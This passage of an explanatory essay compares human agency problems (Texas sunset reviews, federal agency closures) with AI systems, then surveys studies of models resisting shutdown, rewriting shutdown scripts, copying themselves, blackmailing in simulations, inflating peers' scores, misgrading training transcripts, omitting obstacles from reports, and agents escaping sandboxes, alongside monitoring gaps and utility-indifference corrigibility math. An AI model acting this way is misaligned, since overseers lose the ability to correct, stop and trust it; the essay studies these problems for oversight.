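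Eleven of the 63 New Deal agencies had an end date or a fixed budget from the start. They lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant once Boin and colleagues allowed for other differences between the agencies. Eleven agencies are too few to rule out a real effect. Boin and colleagues suggest that an end date may even protect an agency for a while, because its critics see no need to attack something due to disappear.

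### The Texas procedure

Texas has applied a sunset law to most of its state agencies since 1977. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 bodies are due for review over the next 12 years. Some, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, undergo review but cannot expire. Most courts and universities are exempt from review.

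The commission has 12 members, made up of five senators, five members of the state House of Representatives and two members of the public. A review takes almost two years from start to finish:

1. The agency writes an evaluation of itself.
2. The commission's staff, about 30 people, interview the agency's employees and outsiders, then publish recommendations. People can comment in confidence before the report appears.
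3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency replies, and later votes on what to recommend.
4. The legislature considers a bill to continue the agency, usually for another 12 years. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs.

An agency under sunset review gives the first account of its own performance, as a failing project's staff do. But employees and customers can contradict that account in confidential comments, and the agency can't stop the review by withholding information, because its end date stays the same.

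Legislators can amend the Texas commission's proposals, unlike the list from a military base closure commission. They can remove a recommendation that would hurt a favoured agency and leave the rest.

### What the Texas reviews have achieved

By September 2025 the commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programmes, including some more than once. Texas had wholly abolished 42 and had merged 54 others or moved their functions. Outright abolition therefore followed about 7 percent of reviews, and abolition, merger or transfer followed about 16 percent. Outright abolition has also become rare. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) counted 38 abolished and 46 merged or transferred, so Texas wholly abolished only four more in the next eight years.

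The 96 endings over 48 years average two a year among roughly 130 bodies, or 1.5 percent a year. That is lower than the 3.9 percent for Lewis's federal agencies, most of which had no end date. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Lewis followed agencies from their creation and young agencies close more often. Still, these figures provide no evidence that making closure the default has made Texas agencies short-lived.

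An agency can expire without its work stopping, as happened with the Texas Lottery Commission in 2025. Its sunset review found that it had been too passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The legislature passed neither of the two bills that would have continued the commission, and it ceased to exist on 1 September. A separate law moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the state's licensing department. The lottery itself now has an end date of 1 September 2029.

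The sunset commission claims much larger benefits than one would expect from the number of closures. In *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, it credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission. The total averages about $27 million a year over 40 years.

About an eighth of the total is a forecast. The commission expects the reviews that ended in 2025 to save $135 million over the next five years. All of these savings would come from the prison department, which the legislature kept, and most depend on the department moving inmates through rehabilitation programmes faster. The recommendations for two other agencies cost money. The state may well save what the commission expects, but it could have ordered the same change without threatening to abolish the department.

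The commission also reports that since 2001, 80 percent of its recommendations for new laws have passed. Mulverhill contrasts this with the roughly 20 percent of all bills that pass. But 10 of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who can judge what their colleagues will accept, and a bill that keeps an agency open has an advantage over most other bills.

Sunset reviews seem better at removing parts of an agency's work than at closing the agency. In the 2021 and 2023 legislative sessions, they eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 people and businesses held the eliminated credentials. A legislature can abolish such a licence without having to decide who will take over an essential service, such as running prisons.

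### Renewal bills and special sessions

When a bill must pass, people try to attach other measures to it. Suppose renewing an agency is worth 100 to the public, and a trade association wants an amendment that would bring its members 5 and cost everyone else 10. Legislators would reject the amendment if it were a separate bill. But if it is attached to the renewal, the public is still 90 better off than if the agency expired, so legislators may accept it to avoid missing the deadline.

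The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, argues that special interests have used the process in this way to expand government. It wants renewal bills to lose their must-pass status, and proposes sending policy changes through the legislature's ordinary committees. That would make it harder to attach either favours or useful reforms to renewal bills.

Reviews also attract lobbying from people who depend on an agency's rules. A proposal by the commission's staff in 2014–15 to deregulate or transfer several health-related licensing programmes drew about 2,500 comments. Some may have come from people with useful knowledge of the work, and others from licence holders who wanted to keep competitors out.

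The deadline can also put the legislature in a difficult position. In 2009 it failed to pass the bill for the Texas Department of Transportation and had to hold a special session to keep the department going. In 2017 it failed to renew the Texas Medical Board and four boards that licensed mental health workers, and Governor Greg Abbott put their renewal at the top of the agenda for another special session. The medical board still exists, and Texas later put regulation of the four mental health professions under one new agency.

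Texas could not easily let the regulation of doctors lapse. Staff at an agency that the state can't do without know that the threat of expiry is weak, and anyone able to block the agency's renewal bill can demand something in return for letting it through. A sunset law therefore threatens small, dispensable agencies most, though larger ones may do more harm if they perform badly.

### Sunset laws in other states

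Colorado adopted the first general sunset law in 1976. Texas followed in 1977, and 34 more states have since adopted some form of the sunset process, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws.

It is hard to tell from such a history whether the laws reduce spending. Mulverhill notes that states typically pass them when government budgets are rising. If spending would have slowed afterwards anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the law. If legislators were unable to control spending before, they may also be unable to let agencies expire. A law that requires a serious review every 12 years also differs greatly from one that legislators can satisfy by renewing everything in a single bill.

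### Federal closures without a sunset law

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to close or shrink several federal agencies by executive action. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Lewis found that agencies were twice as likely to end under this kind of unified control.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of America's foreign aid, had existed since 1961, and a 1998 law recognized it as an agency. In early 2025 the administration put most of its staff on leave and cancelled most of its programmes. A federal judge ruled in March that the way officials were dismantling it probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained, although Congress had not passed a law to abolish USAID.

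The Department of Education kept its legal existence but lost about half of its staff. In May 2025 a judge ordered the government to reinstate employees, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead while the case continued. In November a judge ruled that it was unlawful to dismantle the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small agency that funds libraries, and in December the agency restored the grants it had cancelled.

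Legal protection therefore saved one agency's grants, preserved another agency mainly in name and barely delayed the closure of USAID. Much depended on what happened while the courts were deciding. Delay helped the manufacturer of the drug Makena, which stayed on sale throughout the appeal. But delay hurts an agency whose staff have already left, because they find other jobs and its partners close their projects, so the agency may have little left to reopen even if it wins.

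The studies of agency survival would miss some of this. Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal terminations, partly because they thought governments rarely leave an agency in existence but unable to function. Their method would count an education department that had lost half its staff as having survived.

In July 2025 Congress cancelled two years of funding, $1.1 billion in total, that it had already promised the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Congress had created the corporation, a private non-profit company, to distribute money to public radio and television stations. The corporation began to close within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. A lawsuit over who had the authority to close the corporation could not have replaced the money.

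## Where the comparison with AI systems fails

The agents described so far were people or organizations run by people. A language model that can run programs and send email is also an agent when it works for someone, and its developer may decide to switch it off or replace it. Researchers disagree about whether the record of unfaithful human agents shows how much harm such a system could do.

### The dispute over the economic record

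The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the record is reassuring. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals and gather influence until people lost control. Hanson points out that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, as clever as an agent can be, yet the losses in these models are modest. He expects losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so principals would still come out ahead. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off choosing cleverer ministers. He thinks anyone who believes AI systems are different has to show why.

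Some estimates fit his view. Taylor, for example, put the cost of entrenched chief executives at about 3 percent of shareholder value. But the principal in these models is usually as rational as the agent and knows everything the agent could do. Holmström's employer knew that the manager would add 10 to her figures, so it subtracted 10 and lost nothing to the padding. If she finds a way to pad that takes a quarter as much effort, and the employer doesn't know about it, she adds 40 while the employer still subtracts 10. Its estimate of her ability is then 6 points too high, which is enough to save her job in the first example.

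Few economic models give the agent a large advantage in ability over the principal. Many also allow the agent only a few actions, such as working or shirking, so the worst possible outcome is the loss from shirking. An economist could add a disastrous action that the principal hasn't thought of, but then the model would produce a disaster only because the economist had included one. The models are therefore weak evidence for or against such disasters. Hanson could fairly reply that critics can always find some case a theory hasn't covered. The economic literature doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof, which depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as it did with the grounded aircraft.

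In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong discusses the example of the young king. Richard III, protector of the boy king Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, so Hanson's conclusion holds only if institutions or rivals can also restrain AI systems.

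Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that he had picked only rulers who were deposed. If advisers deposed adult rulers as often as child rulers, his examples would be no evidence that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. His point about institutions doesn't depend on that comparison, but it has limits too, since courts punished the V.C. Summer executives only after the money was gone.

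The outcome Christiano fears may not require a large loss on any single task. If each year AI systems gained control of 2 percent of what people still controlled, people would have lost control of half of what they started with after about 34 years. Models of a single contract don't cover what agents do with their gains afterwards.

### Pay, careers and punishment

In most of the models in earlier sections, agents resist dismissal because they would lose something, such as pay. An AI system earns no salary. If it has nothing to lose, it has no reason to hide a bad result, and its developer can get honest reports without paying for them. A rival also can't tempt it to abandon a good project by offering it a job.

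An AI system may have a reason to keep running. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the *instrumental convergence* argument that almost any goal gives a system such a reason, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. This would apply even to a chess program that aims only to win its current game.

A system in this position has more at stake than most employees because it has no other job to go to. Suppose an employee's job is worth 40 to her and she could find another worth 30. She would lose 10 if dismissed, and in the earlier contest between two employees she would spend a quarter of that, or 2.5, on lobbying. A system with no alternative would lose all 40, so it would spend 10.

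Fear of the law also restrains people. If a lie gains an executive 5 but carries a one in five chance of a penalty of 30, the average penalty is 6, more than she gains, so she tells the truth. Courts can't imprison an AI system. Its developer can delete or retrain it, but a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose, like the owners of an insolvent bank.

The companies that build AI systems have revenue to protect, and their managers have careers and reputations to protect. Courts can punish those managers, as they punished SCANA's executives. The evidence about employees and regulated firms therefore applies more directly to these companies than to the AI systems they build.

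### Copies, memory and speed

When a mechanic dies, his firm loses whatever only he knew. A developer can start another copy of a model within minutes, so a single copy can't easily make itself as hard to replace as Terry Childs did in San Francisco. The model as a whole can still become hard to replace if customers build their work around it.

Copies of an AI system tend to make the same mistakes, which can help or harm. In the earlier example, four managers each had a 40 percent chance of softening a warning, so it got through unchanged only 13 percent of the time. Four copies that always acted alike would either all soften it or all pass it on, so it would get through unchanged 60 percent of the time. Acting alike does harm when a company uses two reviewers to look for a fault that each misses half the time. Two people who err independently would both miss it 25 percent of the time, while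 two identical copies would both miss it 50 percent of the time.

A copy may also be a poor judge of another copy. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* cites recent findings that models protected other models from shutdown, for example by inflating those models' scores, often without an explicit incentive. Employees sometimes protect colleagues too, but they also compete with them for jobs and promotions.

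A dishonest employee has to keep her story consistent for years. Many AI systems begin each task with no memory of the last, which makes a long deception difficult unless they can leave themselves notes. However, an AI system might be able to avoid replacement by copying itself, which an employee can't do. According to Chin, the research organization Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. In about 2 percent of tests, o1 tried to copy itself over its successor or otherwise interfere with the replacement. Apollo designed these tests to show whether o1 could find such a strategy, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would interfere in ordinary use.

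Speed favours the agent when people need time to decide. If a system works 50 times as fast as a person, a week's delay gives it time to do almost a year of a person's work. The 72 hours a judge's office takes to review an urgent request from a mine would give it about five months. But speed also lets developers run thousands of tests in the time an employer needs for one appraisal.

### Whether AI systems resist replacement

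A head teacher can discount a teacher's plea to keep her job because the teacher's motive is obvious, but a developer can't be sure what an AI system will pursue. The system's goals come partly from training and partly from the instructions it receives, so it might accept replacement without objection or resist for a reason nobody has thought of.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025 on 16 models from several developers. By Chin's account, each model did routine tasks in a simulated company's email system, where messages showed that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals. Several models threatened to expose the affair. Telling them not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not stop it. Anthropic said that it had not seen such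 conduct in real use.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's later explanation. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few examples of using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story another name. The blackmail would harm a real executive just as much, but on this explanation it needn't reflect a settled wish to survive.

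A second series of tests used no story. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before they finished. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. The later paper on this work, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and reports that the results depended on how clear the instructions were and where they appeared.

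Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown priority. But according to Chin, xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with shutdown in about 90 percent of runs with strengthened instructions. Unclear instructions therefore explain some of the resistance but probably not all of it.

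In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI deception with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers of a chimpanzee called Nim had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see, which became clear only when the psychologist Herb Terrace counted the signs systematically. Summerfield and colleagues think many studies of AI deception similarly rely on striking anecdotes and lack proper comparisons. In one study, researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that it had broken rules to do so. Summerfield and colleagues claim only that the evidence up to mid-2025 could not support strong claims that AI systems are safe or unsafe.

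Two studies from 2026 address part of this criticism. In one of them, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues gave 23 models 1,000 choices between a system in use and a replacement with slightly better average test scores. Each model judged every case twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the system in use in the first role but replacing it in the second.

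Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40 percent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. Models often invented switching costs when they played the system in use, then dismissed those costs in the other role. This amounts to exaggerating C in the decision rule. Exaggerating C is most likely to change the decision when the choice is close, and the reversals were indeed most common when the replacement was only slightly better.

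A model that argues for whichever side it represents would also reverse itself. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same cases as outsiders. Overall, the outsider's verdict agreed more with the replacement's, which suggests that the system in use was more biased. But when the scores were very close, one model they examined in detail mostly favored the system in use when judging as an outsider, so the replacement may have been more biased in those cases.

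A low rate isn't always a good sign either. When the researchers used real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to give way to models with worse scores than its own. A developer that followed its advice in those cases would dismiss a system it should have kept.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 trials to test whether seven recent models stop when told to. The trials inserted requests to stop into records of programming work, and the models could check whether a request came from the authorized operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on one set of tasks, 1.4 percent on another and 3.6 percent on a third, Terminal-Bench 2. Even a rate of 0.3 percent could matter at scale, because a company that stopped 10,000 tasks a day would see 30 of them continue.

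The researchers also ran a smaller test in which models had no way to check a request. In another test, the researchers hid a false request in a file the model had to read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, could check the request | Did not comply, could not check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
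| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. A system may have good reason to ignore an order of unknown origin, as Childs claimed he had. But on recorded sessions with real programmers, about 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first.

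Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a system would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. Most of the agents in earlier sections protected themselves in this way. SCANA's executives, for example, withheld the forecast that might have led regulators to act.

### Testing and retraining

Developers can test their systems in ways that no employer can test staff. Before giving a system any real work, a developer can put it through the same crisis 1,000 times with one fact changed, or ask it to judge its own shutdown as if it were the replacement. A board can't do this with its chief executive, and economists who study chief executives can only study the dismissals that happen to occur.

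The advantage shrinks if the system can recognize a test and change its behavior, as a teacher might for an announced classroom visit. Suppose a model resists replacement 10 percent of the time in real use but only 1 percent of the time when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests in ten. The developer will measure a rate of 1.9 percent. The developer could correct this figure if it knew how often the model recognized tests, but the model's output doesn't always show this.

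Chin reports that in Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was being evaluated, its rate of reversals fell from 33 to 20 percent. But the drop could be due to chance, because the model's ordinary rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points. A version of the model without extended reasoning did not improve.

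Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the models had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so even in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that the situation might be a test, compared with 4 of the other 8. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce bad conduct, partly by trying them on this model, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

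More realistic tests may be harder for models to recognize as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts from tests built on real programmers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use, while those from standard programming tests scored about 0.95 or more. The scores measure what the two judging models could detect, which may differ from what the tested models noticed.

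A developer can also retrain an AI agent, changing what it tends to do instead of paying or threatening it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations like those in three of their tests. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's values, it fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct as much with one twenty-eighth of the text, and improved the model's behaviour more in a broader assessment.

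Training directly on a test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original evaluation (The Next Web, 2026). But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar situations, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar ones far more often than several later models. Those two models also had the lowest reversal rates in Migliarini and colleagues' study. They may have learned to judge fairly, or only to give way whenever their own replacement comes up. The second explanation would fit Sonnet 4.5's deference to weaker rivals.

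Developers increasingly use models to grade the training material for other models, which gives the grading models some influence over their successors. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. When the prompt said that a truthful answer would help train such refusals out of future models, 86 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's replies wrongly said that Claude had complied. The figure was 17 percent when the prompt said that the false answer would have that effect. A stricter definition of compliance cut the wrong answers from 86 to 7 percent, mostly because the model then declined to answer. Four models from other companies gave wrong answers in 1 to 14 percent of replies under the original prompt, but the transcripts involved values that Claude models may be especially inclined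 to defend.

A chief executive who helps choose her directors has a similar influence over those who will judge her, but she doesn't usually write down why she chose them. Claude models sometimes wrote down their reasons. Several wrote that the truthful answer would train away behaviour they considered right, and then gave the false one, so anyone who read their reasoning could have caught them.

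A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, but mentioned it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. In another study, models whose developers monitored their reasoning to prevent cheating seemed to learn to leave their intentions out of it. Punishing a model for what it writes may therefore teach it to disclose less, just as project staff who faced suspicious auditors learned to hide more.

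## Which countermeasures can be applied to AI systems and their developers

A developer that can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still check the model's work and decide in advance who will switch it off and when. But someone may also need to stop the developer. A company deciding whether to retire a model is the principal, and the model is its agent. The company becomes the agent, with the public as principal, when a government decides whether to stop it from training or selling models. A government could apply the countermeasures it uses for banks and nuclear operators to such a company with little change, but they would need more adaptation for an AI system.

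### Checking the system's work

Like the staff of a failing project, an AI system that reports on its own work can leave out bad news. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two models the company released in November 2026 were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

A company can depend less on an AI system's reports about its own work if it keeps a log that the system can't edit and repeats a random sample of the system's tasks. If the system hides a failure in 2 percent of its tasks, repeating 50 tasks gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one hidden failure, and repeating 150 gives a 95 percent chance. These odds hold only if the system can't tell which tasks will be in the sample.

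The log also has to be complete. In 2026, the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Deciding to stop it

A manager whose product depends on an AI system is poorly placed to decide whether to stop it, for the same reason that a director who approved a failing project is poorly placed to decide whether to end it. Someone else needs both the authority and the technical means to stop the system.

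OpenAI introduced a stopping rule after July 2026, when many of its AI agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Whoever wants to continue must therefore show that the alarm is false, and the agent no longer benefits from a delay in the investigation.

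The rule has weaknesses. The research team may want its own work to continue, and a fast system can do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a model might be judging another that is closely related to it.

### Permission that expires

A company can also give a system access to its computers for one day at a time, so that the system stops unless somebody renews the access. Like a sunset law, this works poorly if nobody reviews each renewal properly. A company running 1,000 systems and spending two minutes a day on each would need 33 hours of staff time a day, and staff would probably start renewing access without checking. Weekly renewal would cut this to 33 hours a week, but a faulty system could then run for up to seven days. Daily renewal therefore makes most sense for the few systems that could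 do the most harm. None of them should hold the password that renews its own access.

Stopping an AI system suddenly can also be dangerous. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give the example of a system constructing a building. If it abruptly stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. The company therefore has to work out a safe way to stop the system in advance.

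### A tested replacement

Expiry is not a credible threat if the company can't manage without the system, as Texas found with its medical board. A company can prepare by regularly giving, say, 5 percent of the work to a different system, so that it knows how good the replacement is (R in the decision rule) and what switching would involve (C).

When users don't accept a replacement model, their objections can lead the developer to restore the old one, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred the way GPT-4o conversed.

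On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and it did so on 13 February. It said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. The closure was only partial, because software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

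The model may also have become a liability. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), mentions eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry says these concerns prompted the model's retirement, but an AI system wrote the entry, and OpenAI cited low use as the reason.

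GPT-4o did not need a plan to protect itself, because its agreeable manner led people to defend it. If the claims in the lawsuits are true, that manner also made it dangerous.

### Retirement without deletion

A developer can also reduce what a system loses by being retired, much as severance pay does for a dismissed executive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so Anthropic could later run the model again. Storing them is cheap, but keeping many models available to the public is expensive because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*.

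Anthropic also promised to interview each model when it is retired and to write a report on it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says retiring models may pose risks to AI safety and to the models' welfare.

In the earlier contest, a system with 40 at stake would spend 10 on lobbying to stay in use. If its developer promised to store its weights after shutdown, and the system valued that at 30, it would have only 10 at stake and would spend 2.5. But the promise helps only if the system believes it and cares about continuing to exist. A system that resists shutdown because it wants to finish a maths problem gains nothing from having its weights stored.

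Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3, which remains available to all paying users. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that user demand was one reason. Such exceptions could weaken the policy, because a model could stay in use by making users fond of it.

### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

In theory, a developer could go further and design a system's goals so that it loses nothing by being shut down. Suppose a system values finishing its work at 100 and being shut down at 0, and its operators are 50% likely to press a shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is 50. If it loses 10 in work by disabling the button, it is still sure of 90, so it disables the button. The developer could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward were 150, the system would try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.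 With a reward of 100, shutdown would be worth as much to the system as finishing its work, so it would have no reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

The right reward changes with the system's prospects. *Utility indifference*, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Soares and colleagues define the system's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, as

U = N if nobody presses the button,

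U = S + f if somebody does.

N measures success at its ordinary work and S measures how well it shuts down. The correction f is

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses).

The system calculates f for each action it considers before the button is either pressed or not pressed. Whatever action it takes, it then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Disabling the button yields a utility of 90 and leaving it alone yields 100, so the system leaves it alone. Once somebody presses the button, nothing the system does can change f, so its best choice is to shut down properly.

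Soares and colleagues set five requirements for such a system and showed that this design fails three of them.

| Requirement | Result under utility indifference |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Met |
| Don't prevent anyone from pressing it | Fails in some cases |
| Don't cause anyone to press it | Fails in some cases |
| Build only systems that also obey shutdown | Fails |
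| Otherwise do the ordinary work | Met, but the system acts as if nobody will press the button |

The failure with other systems follows from the formula. Suppose the system is writing software to run some machines, and making that software obey the button would lower N from 100 to 99. If the software doesn't obey, the machines will keep running after a shutdown, which lowers S from 0 to −1,000. But f then rises to 1,100, so the system's expected score is still 100 if somebody presses the button. With obedient software it is only 99, so the system won't give up even 1 point to keep the machines under control.

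The formula can also make a system seek shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Expected N without a press is then 10, and f makes a shutdown worth 10 too, so the system builds the device. A system that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that its operators would press it. By the same reasoning, a system would remove a device that pressed the button after good luck.

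Later papers have narrowed these problems without clearly solving them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simpler version of utility indifference, which gives the system the reward it would expect once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. If reaching that point is worth 40 and avoiding it is worth 100, the system avoids it. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference works. One condition is that people can still shut down everything the system has built, which the formula does not ensure.

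*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims that a different method can be applied to any goal and meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for systems that an AI builds. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the system's goal, and argues that developers can overcome the objection that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on a system causing its own shutdown, since people might want it to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

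Developers can't yet apply any of this directly to a language model, because they don't write its goals as a formula. They could add a similar correction to the rewards they use in training, but the model might not learn the goal those rewards were meant to teach. Soares and colleagues present their formula as a toy model for understanding the problem, not as a design for a real button.

### Developers' promises to pause

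A company that builds AI systems can promise to stop if the systems become too dangerous, but competition makes it hard to commit to this. Suppose a developer values the reduction in risk from a three-month pause at 20. The pause would cost it 10 in lost business if its rivals also paused, and 30 if they didn't. The developer will pause only if its rivals do, so a promise to pause regardless isn't credible.

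In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new position is easier to believe, but it gives little protection in a close race, because if two equally advanced developers followed it, neither would pause.

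OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk until the company has specified suitable safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level on 1 September 2026. By late October it was also selling GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the Critical level, at half the price of the previous Terra. This may be consistent with the framework, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient.

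OpenAI has nevertheless paused some work at a real cost. In August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts estimated the cost of the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

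In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training on 1 October after 11 days and disclosed this on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI's test agents found further ways to escape, which the company said it had fixed.

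Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. This model omits known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra, so the delay may not have solved the reporting problem.

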